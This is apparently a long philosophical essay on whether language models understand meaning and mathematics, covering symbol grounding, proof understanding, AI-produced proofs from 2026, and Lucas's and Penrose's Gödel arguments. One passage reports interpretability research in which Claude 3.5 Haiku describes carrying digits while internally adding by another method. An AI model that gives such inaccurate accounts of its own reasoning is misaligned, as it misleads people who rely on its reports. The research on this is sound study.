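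In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk well enough, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. They defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and concluded that nobody can learn this relation from the words alone.

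The octopus story's prediction about performance has not held up for language models. They give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing about both, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. This success does not refute the story's claim about meaning, for the same reason that fluent answers could not refute Searle.

Harnad's position has changed little. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), he admits that he did not expect ChatGPT to do so much, and says that nobody fully understands how it can. He still denies that it understands, because it lacks any direct connection between words and things. He attributes its success partly to the fact that people whose words are grounded wrote the text it was trained on. He suggests that, at a large enough scale, patterns in that text come to resemble patterns in the world.

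A meaning borrowed from other speakers can be as good as one learned firsthand. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. We also refer to Julius Caesar, though nobody alive has met him. A language model might refer to elms in the same way, by using a word that belongs to our language. Harnad can answer that Putnam had seen plenty of other trees. If the dictionary studies are a good guide, a borrower needs at least a small stock of grounded words, and a model trained only on text has none.

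Researchers have looked for effects of this lack. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge how similar pairs of colours, musical notes and tastes are. They gave the colours only as written codes, but from the models' answers they could reconstruct the colour circle, in which violet lies between blue and red. People blind from birth can also learn a good deal about how colours are related. But Newman's objection applies here, because one can know how colours are arranged without knowing which colour is which.

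Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked language models to rate about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated on scales such as how pleasant the thing is, how strongly one experiences it by sight or smell, and how much one uses the hands or mouth with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses or bodily action, less close on the sensory scales, and furthest away on the bodily action scales. Models that had also learned from images did better on the scales related to vision. A supporter of grounding would expect these results, though the differences were a matter of degree and the models' sensory ratings were far from random. The study also measured only ratings, and a model might know how people use a flower without matching the average person's score for it.

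In another experiment from 2025, Shuyu Wu, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues trained small networks on conversations between parents and children. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for a thing present in the scene and one for the spoken word, so a model could not match them by their form. The models learned to use a horse in the scene to predict the spoken word "horse", and the researchers traced this to particular components in the middle layers. The result shows how a network can come to link words with a situation. But in this experiment the situation reached the network as more codes, as Searle said of the camera's input.

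In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to the senses, links between words, and agreement between speakers. The title refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models compute with in place of symbols. Harnad's problem concerns *referential* grounding, which makes an inner state be about a particular thing. They argue that a state is grounded in this way when it carries information about the thing and the system's history has given it the function of carrying that information. They think cameras and bodies are not the main issue, since a camera does not guarantee referential grounding and a system can have it without one.

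Some language models may have the right history. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Suppose one of its inner states differs between cities in France and cities elsewhere, and raters reward correct answers about where cities are. Training then preserves the state because it matches a fact about the cities, much as Hasso's training preserved his response to the bell because it matched the presence of food. Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state can be about the cities themselves.

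A critic can reply that raters reward what they *believe* about cities, so the state's function might be to match their beliefs. This objection seems weak when raters check the facts, but it fairly describes training in which they reward answers that sound right. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on the kind of training. In mathematics, for example, if developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, the reward depends only on the form of what the model writes. By Mollo and Millière's reasoning, this training would give the model's inner states the function of getting proofs accepted, and would not connect its numerals with eggs or coins. Rewarding the same model for making a shop's accounts agree with the money in the till would give those numerals some of the outside use that Wittgenstein asked for.

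## What is there to understand in a proof beyond its correctness?

Developers who reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof reward only correctness. Mathematicians usually want more from a proof. They keep looking for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts, which would be pointless if a proof only showed that a theorem is true. Avigad uses a fact about sums of squares that goes back to the ancient mathematician Diophantus to illustrate what they hope to gain.

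### Two proofs about sums of squares

The number 5 equals 2² + 1², and 13 equals 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product.

The algebraic proof needs three lines:

1. (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²
2. = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)
3. = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

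Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the proof, but a reader may well wonder how anyone thought to subtract 2abcd in line 2 and then add it back. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described this complaint in *Science and Method* (1908). He wrote that most readers want to know both that the steps of a proof are valid and "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". If the order seems arbitrary, readers feel that something is missing.

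The other proof uses *Gaussian integers*, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. The *conjugate* of a + bi is a − bi. Multiplying a number by its conjugate gives its *norm*, and (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Now −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and swapping them throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates. If we write N(α) for the norm of α and α* for its conjugate, then

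N(αβ) = αβ × α*β* = αα* × ββ* = N(α) × N(β).

If x is the norm of α and y is the norm of β, then xy is the norm of αβ, so xy is a sum of two squares.

The norm proof establishes the same theorem, but its readers also learn where the squares in line 3 come from. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the norm of that number is the sum in line 3. Readers can also see why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. Both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i have norm 13, so multiplying either by 2 + i, which has norm 5, gives a number with norm 65. The products are 4 + 7i and 8 − i.

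Replacing i with the square root of −2 gives numbers whose norms have the form a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two such norms also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1²; their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². Someone who knew only the algebraic proof would have to find another lucky rearrangement to prove this.

Avigad reports that the norm proof typically gives people an "aha moment" and pleases even experts. That feeling alone is weak evidence of understanding, since Leibniz's readers felt they had grasped "the fastest motion", an idea he argued was contradictory. Being able to prove the result about a² + 2b² after seeing the norm proof is better evidence.

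### The mutilated chessboard

A chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes cannot cover them if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other.

John McCarthy proposed the problem in 1964 as a "tough nut" for proof procedures. A resolution program receives it as clauses, built from 108 basic statements of the form "a domino lies here", one for each place a domino could lie. Of these clauses, 62 require some domino to cover each square, and another 282 forbid two dominoes from covering the same square. The 344 clauses cannot all be true, so a resolution proof exists, but none of them encodes the squares' colours.

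In 2001 Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof for the mutilated chessboard problem grows exponentially with the side of the board. A program that uses only resolution therefore cannot solve large boards quickly, however well it chooses its steps, because no short proof exists.

Many theorems about the difficulty of problems depend on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found refutation of one popular assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses it in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Dantchev and Riis proved without this assumption that every resolution proof needs that many steps, so their result still stands.

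Their result does not apply to *cutting planes*, a formal system that can add up inequalities and has a short proof. Each of the 108 places where a domino could lie is assigned the number 1 if a domino lies there and 0 if not. For every square, the numbers of the places that include it must add up to 1. Adding these sums gives 32 for the 32 white squares and 30 for the 30 black squares. But each place includes one white and one black square, so both totals count the same dominoes, and 32 would have to equal 30.

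The proof is now easy to write down, but someone still has to think of adding up the white and black squares separately. Avigad notes that extra definitions and lemmas can make proofs much shorter, but that symbolic methods are poorly equipped to find them. A short proof can also do without the colouring idea. In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere published short proofs for mutilated chessboards, in a different extension of resolution, that rearrange dominoes instead. They chose this argument because it was easier for a computer to find.

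Length is therefore only a rough guide to how much there is to understand in a proof, and what a person can do with the argument is more informative. Someone who knows the colouring argument can tell at once that dominoes also cannot cover a 10-by-10 board without opposite corners, or an ordinary board missing any two squares of the same colour. A program that has found a resolution proof for one board has to start again for each of the others.

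### Proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof used a computer to check far more cases than anyone wanted to check by hand, and it caused a long controversy. The mathematician William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared the critics to people who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not want it after all.

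Later computer proofs are much longer. A *Pythagorean triple* is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that we can colour every whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple has only one colour, but that we can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour that many numbers. Symmetries and other shortcuts reduced the work to nearly a trillion cases, which a supercomputer checked in about two days, producing a proof of about 200 terabytes. A person who read a page of 3,000 characters every minute, without a break, would need more than 120,000 years to read it.

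We can follow small parts of the argument. In one successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, for example, 625 and 7,800 share one colour, while 5,180 and 5,865 share the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot take either colour. This explains why that one colouring cannot be extended, but nobody can give a comparable explanation for all such colourings at once.

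A computer's failure to explain a result counts against its understanding only if the result has an explanation, and the limit of 7,824 in the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem may not have one. The mutilated chessboard problem has a short argument that a resolution program misses, but the limit of 7,824 may follow from a huge number of small facts with no common reason behind them. If so, a cleverer mathematician would not have had any insight that the solver lacks.

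### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad supports the ability account of understanding with the example of a teacher who says that a student understands complex analysis. If we ask what that means, the teacher will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems she can apply. The account also applies to concepts. Understanding what a group is, in the algebraist's sense, includes recognising groups, giving examples of them, telling different kinds apart and applying theorems about them. Although an object either is a group or is not, understanding of the concept comes in degrees, because a student can have some of these abilities without others.

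The account suggests ways to test a reader of the two short proofs.

| Ability | Sums of two squares | Mutilated chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Why does 65 work in two ways? | Why do the colours of the missing squares matter? |
| Generalising | Does a similar theorem hold for a² + 2b²? | Which other pairs of squares could we remove with the same result? |
| Transferring the idea | Can a Gaussian integer of norm 5 divide one of norm 13? | Can a knight return to its starting square in an odd number of moves? |
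| Spotting a wrong statement | "The product of two sums of three squares is a sum of three squares." | "Dominoes can cover any board with equal numbers of black and white squares." |

The answer to both questions about transfer is no. If one Gaussian integer divides another, its norm divides the other's norm, but 5 does not divide 13. A knight changes colour with every move, so after an odd number of moves it stands on the wrong colour. The statement about three squares fails for 3 × 5, because 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares but 15 is not. The statement about dominoes fails if a corner square has lost both its neighbours.

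Critics may object that such abilities are only signs of understanding, as a fever is a sign of infection. Researchers in mathematics education often distinguish a student's *procedural* knowledge, the ability to carry out calculations, from a deeper *conceptual* knowledge that lets her deal with new problems. On this view, she answers correctly because she understands, so her understanding must be something other than her answers.

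Avigad replies that a good description of abilities can explain performance as well as record it. Adding multi-digit numbers, for example, depends on being able to add single digits and keep track of place value. If we know which abilities depend on which, we can explain why a pupil gets 23 + 45 right and 27 + 45 wrong. He thinks a theory of mathematical understanding can leave other sciences to find out how brains or computers produce these abilities.

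This is a good answer to critics who treat an ability as a list of correct responses. A student who has memorised the norm proof can recite it perfectly but may not know what to do with a² + 2b². The reply also makes it harder to judge a machine by its results. If understanding consists in how abilities fit together, two systems could give the same answers to an exam while one understood much less, and we might have to ask different questions or look inside them to find out which.

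### What the AI proofs of 2026 contained

A plain resolution program cannot answer any of the questions in the table unless someone formalises them first, and even then it cannot explain its answers. Language models can attempt all of them, but the chessboard argument appears in many books and web pages, so a model may just be repeating it. Research problems whose answers nobody has published are a better test.

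In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems under the name First Proof. They had solved each one in about five pages and kept the solutions private. Avigad (2026) reports in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved six. Experts judged one solution from an OpenAI model "completely correct and also quite beautiful".

Most of the solutions were less pleasant to read. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found their main ideas often "completely unclear". Litt observed that people who solve a hard problem often invent new objects and terms to describe what they are doing, while the models "just plow ahead". OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct, so outside mathematicians had to find out. A system that cannot tell its good proofs from its bad ones is bad at spotting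 wrong statements, even if some of its good proofs are beautiful.

By October the results were far more impressive. OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three papers have been retracted because of a sign error and that around 45% came with Lean code. He counts 290 cases with code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so checking the code in Lean cannot confirm that theorem.

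The range of these results is strong evidence that the model can use ideas far from where it learned them. Bessis, writing before the October release, had expected AI to profit from what he calls the *Overhang*: problems in one part of the literature that a concept from another part would solve, if somebody noticed the connection. He had met a case himself when one of his proudest inventions turned out to be essentially the same as a construction from a different branch of mathematics. A human mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, while a model can learn from nearly the whole literature. Avigad counts it as a form of understanding to recognise that a statement about numbers is an instance of a general theorem in algebra. A model that does this should get the same credit, even if some people may feel that connecting two old results is less creative than inventing something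 new.

AI proofs also have a recognisable style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI proofs and human proofs cite. The citations in separate AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled those in human proofs. Human authors tended to cite later, established theorems directly, while the models built long chains of argument from basic tools. The difference was more likely to appear in more complex proofs.

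When a model proves a result from basic tools instead of citing a general theorem, it does not necessarily mean that the model failed to see which theorem applied or lacks understanding. Someone who derives a result this way may understand it very well, and a person can cite a powerful theorem without understanding it. The style does make the proofs harder for people to learn from, because an expert who sees a familiar theorem cited knows immediately what kind of argument to expect.

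### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the *Riemann hypothesis* that he had found with its model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work in which Alpöge guided the model. The proof is hard to read because it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and was released with no paper to explain it.

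Within a day, mathematicians had established that the proof was correct. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The theorem statement was the one already in mathlib, which experts had examined carefully.

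Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. According to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. Mathematicians soon had an outline of the argument, but the full proofs of those hypotheses were still available only in Lean.

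Much of the original proof's length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had admitted to making the proof long partly for fun. The original's 17 million lines are therefore not a measure of how deep the theorem is. Finding a version two hundred times shorter takes some ability to tell what an argument needs, but less of it where the excess was deliberate padding.

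De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician can in principle work through an ordinary proof herself, so she need not take anyone's word for the theorem. With the Riemann proof, she can run the checkers herself, but she relies on software to check an argument she cannot follow. De Toffoli and Duede also note that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Bessis thinks such mistakes are usually easy to repair because the author knew what the proof was meant to do.

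"Empty" seems too strong, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would let mathematicians delete the condition from the many theorems they have proved over the past century of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". But a proof of something that everyone already accepts brings no such benefit. Math, Inc. finished formalising the sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions before a team of volunteers could, and Avigad calls the formal proof, by itself, "close to worthless", since nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the theorem better and to build a library that others could use.

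Bessis defends the same priorities with an example from his own career. The hard part of one of his best theorems was finding the definitions, after which the proof was almost routine. Mathematicians have traditionally rewarded the person who proves a theorem, and this worked well because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without first inventing useful concepts. If a machine can prove theorems without inventing such concepts, rewarding proofs no longer reliably rewards useful concepts. Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. He said he did not expect that exact scenario, and he underestimated the length.

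None of this settles whether Claude understands its proof. A brilliant mathematician may write papers that nobody can follow, and Claude may likewise understand a proof that confuses its readers. To find out, we would have to ask Claude questions like those in the table, such as which of the thirteen hypotheses expresses the main idea, or what would go wrong if the same argument were applied to a function for which the corresponding hypothesis is false. Good answers would be evidence of understanding even if the Lean code remained unreadable.

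### Defining a concept and using it

Judging a model by its explanations is also risky, because a model that can define a concept may not be able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan tested for this gap with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to decide whether something was an example of a concept, to produce an example, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

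The models did much worse at these tasks, even for concepts they had just defined correctly. They scored 0.55 at recognising examples, on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means guessing, and they made errors about 40% of the time when producing and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

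These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers' argument about exams is less dated. A teacher can test a pupil's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If nearly everyone who can answer five well-chosen questions about prime numbers understands prime numbers, five questions are enough. But a model might answer all five and then fail a sixth that no human who passed the first five would get wrong. The questions about norms and chessboards are good tests for students for the same reason, but a model should face many more such questions, including some that would seem too easy to ask a person.

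### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. One group of its components estimates that the answer is roughly in the low nineties. Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

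When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it isn't how the model reached it. The model had presumably learned the explanation from texts in which people describe adding, and had separately learned to add.

Other researchers have found equally unfamiliar methods in other models. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that several openly available models do arithmetic with many simple rules, each of which applies only to certain numbers or ranges of answers. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that some models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. These studies examined different models and found different methods, but none found the procedure taught in school.

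People are also bad at describing how their minds work. Someone who has known for decades that 6 + 9 = 15 cannot say how she retrieves it, but we do not conclude that she fails to understand addition. An unusual method does not rule out understanding either. Lindsey and colleagues found that the components for last digits also became active where no sum was written out, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume. Teachers hope to see this ability to use addition without being asked.

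When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained 36 + 59 by describing carrying the 1, its explanation did not justify concluding that it had carried the 1, or that it could do a ten-digit sum the same way. A teacher who heard the same explanation from a pupil could reasonably draw both conclusions.

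## Do Gödel's theorems show that a formal system cannot understand?

Questions about norms, chessboards or sums only sample what a machine can do. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose thought that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 could show that, for every possible machine, a human mathematician can see something the machine cannot.

### How Gödel built an unprovable sentence

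According to the *first incompleteness theorem*, the language of any formal system F that meets three conditions contains a sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. There must be a mechanical way to tell which formulas are axioms and which steps obey the rules. F must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It must also be able to do a certain amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication.

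Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics "can ever be complete". This is true of systems strong enough to serve as a foundation for mathematics, but some weaker ones are complete. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives as examples a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the first-order theory of Euclidean geometry.

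Gödel began by giving every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. Checking whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another is then a calculation in arithmetic, which F can carry out.

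The next step is to construct a sentence about its own provability. Let B(x) be an arithmetical formula that means "If we take formula number x and put x in place of its variable, F does not prove the result." Let b be the number of B(x). The *Gödel sentence* of F, or G for short, is B(b). G is about the sentence we get by taking formula number b, which is B(x), and putting b in place of x. That sentence is B(b), which is G itself. So G is true exactly when F does not prove G, and F can prove this equivalence.

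We can now show that G is true if F is consistent:

1. Suppose that F proves G. The proof has a number, and F can verify by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G.
2. F therefore proves that G is provable. By the equivalence, it also proves not-G.
3. F now proves both G and not-G, so it is inconsistent.
4. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G, and so G is true.

To show that F doesn't prove not-G either, we need a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough to show that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Other systems can prove G. If we add G to F's axioms, the new system proves it in one line but has a Gödel sentence of its own.

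These four steps are elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, and F can carry them out too. The *second incompleteness theorem* depends on formalising them inside F, which gives a proof in F of "if F is consistent, then G" (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel's theorems*). If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its consistency.

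### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the first theorem proves that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
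3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas compared the debate to a game in which his opponent moves first by specifying a machine. If the opponent then adds the machine's Gödel sentence, or even a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences, the result is a new machine with a new sentence it cannot prove. Alan Turing had objected that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that one difference, even a trivial one, is enough, because he wanted to show that minds are different from machines, not that they are better.

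Step 3 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. Lucas's argument requires people to be able to recognise the consistency of any consistent system an opponent might choose, and nobody has shown that they can.

For example, let F consist of Peano's axioms together with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Peano's axioms are enough to prove this, so F is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all of F's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so F is consistent. Anyone who could simply see whether F is consistent could therefore settle the conjecture, but mathematicians worked on it for more than two centuries without settling it.

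Experts have also trusted systems that turned out to be inconsistent. In July 1932 the logician Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the theorems would not apply to a system Church had designed. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved Church's system inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Someone who trusted such a system and claimed to see that its Gödel sentence was true would be wrong.

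The argument still appears in work on AI. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, restates it as the claim that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. People can do this, but programs can also establish the consistency of many formal systems. For example, a program that uses the standard axioms of set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

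### Are people consistent?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam first raised the objection about consistency in 1960, and there is now wide agreement that arguments like Lucas's fail. Lucas reports that Putnam also suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent machine can produce every sentence, so Lucas could not find one that it cannot produce.

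Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system could prove any statement. This is a fair description of people, but a program can withdraw statements too. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method still applies to it.

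A later theorem partly supports Lucas. *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) proves a version of the second theorem for systems that can retract statements, counting only the statements they eventually keep. But to use this result against a machine, we would still have to know that the statements it keeps are consistent. The paper calls it "not an unreasonable hypothesis" that an idealised mathematician's beliefs settle on the truth. That seems right, but Lucas needs more than a reasonable hypothesis. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) identifies a similar problem as the core objection to Lucas and Penrose, namely that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

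Lucas's argument also doesn't rule out every artificial mind, only one that works by fixed rules, with or without some random choices. He allowed that people might one day build something out of valves and relays that had a mind of its own and got the Gödel question right, but he would say that it was not a machine in his sense of the word.

### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose made the more careful claim that mathematicians do not find truths by using a procedure that they could know to be sound. If they knew the procedure and knew that it was sound, they could also see that its Gödel sentence is true, even though the procedure cannot prove that sentence. Mathematicians might still use an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they cannot recognise as sound.

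The same book contains a second argument, meant to go further. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it much more interesting and novel than the first. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to his critics. It runs roughly as follows, where "I am F" means that F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use:

1. Suppose that I am F. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, so I conclude that F is sound.
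2. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". On my supposition, F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ was meant to contain everything I can derive from that assumption.
5. So I am not F.

Penrose connects this with understanding because he thinks understanding lets mathematicians see that rules are sound, and so go beyond them. If no computation can judge truth in this way, no computation can understand mathematics. Unlike Searle, he also thought that sensitive enough questioning would usually reveal a computer's lack of understanding. In 1996 he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as easily and intelligently as one in a dialogue he had written. Language models can now hold such conversations, which counts against his expectations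 about behaviour, but his argument from Gödel must be judged on its own premises.

According to Penrose, Chalmers objected that it is contradictory for a system to know that it is sound. If so, the contradiction comes from step 1 and has nothing to do with computers. Penrose's answer, which is the best defence of his argument, is to restrict the argument to *P-sentences*, which state that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to a P-sentence, because we can program a computer to search for a counterexample and stop only if it finds one. A being that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones can believe that it is always right without contradicting itself, because that belief is not a P-sentence and the being never asserts it. For a theorem-proving program, by contrast, the claim that it proves no false P-sentences amounts to the claim that it is consistent,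 which is a P-sentence. If the program proved that claim about itself, it would be inconsistent.

So a being can trust itself without contradiction, and a program cannot always turn such trust into a proof. But Penrose defined B so that it is always right, and no definition guarantees that people are always right. A person who believes "my methods are reliable" also cannot turn that belief into a P-sentence without knowing which program, if any, describes those methods. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf similarly argued in 1967 that it is consistent with all the facts that he is a Turing machine (an idealised computer) but cannot find out which one.

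Penrose accepted that an unknowable procedure was logically possible, but thought it implausible. He saw no reason why natural selection would have given our ancestors a procedure for advanced mathematics, and he argued that engineers who built a mathematical robot would at least know the methods they had used. But we can know how a system was built without knowing that everything it asserts is true. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model behind its October papers, yet had to withdraw some of those papers.

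He also warned that if human mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. This seems too strong. The contradiction in Frege's system did not make his results about ordinary arithmetic false, and an undiscovered contradiction might likewise not affect any mathematics that engineers or physicists use.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some *diophantine* problems, which ask about whole-number solutions to equations, are absolutely unsolvable, meaning no human reasoning could ever solve them.

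One of these must hold if everything that an idealised human mathematician could ever prove about arithmetic is true. If no machine can list exactly these truths, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, its Gödel sentence is a truth that the mathematician can never prove. As *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes, both alternatives could be true.

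Gödel favoured the first alternative. He thought that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer, and that its special power was finding new axioms. But he did not think his theorems proved the first alternative. In a passage quoted in *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that is "unable to understand completely its own functioning". *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports a consensus that the argument for the disjunction is correct, but finds no compelling evidence for or against either alternative.

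### Can a system check its own consistency?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (November 2026) challenges a different part of the argument. He argues that Peano arithmetic can establish its own consistency if we state consistency as Hilbert did.

The usual consistency sentence states that, for every x, x is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1. In a non-standard interpretation, "every x" also covers infinite numbers, which do not correspond to any real proof. Artemov replaces this sentence with an endless series: 0 is not the number of such a proof, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on. He then describes a procedure that proves each statement in the series:

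1. Given a derivation, measure how complex its formulas are.
2. Construct a definition of truth that works for formulas up to that level. (No single definition inside arithmetic works for all levels.)
3. Prove that every line of the derivation is true by this definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always succeeds. Artemov concludes that a machine can establish the consistency of its own proofs, and that this undercuts Lucas's and Penrose's arguments.

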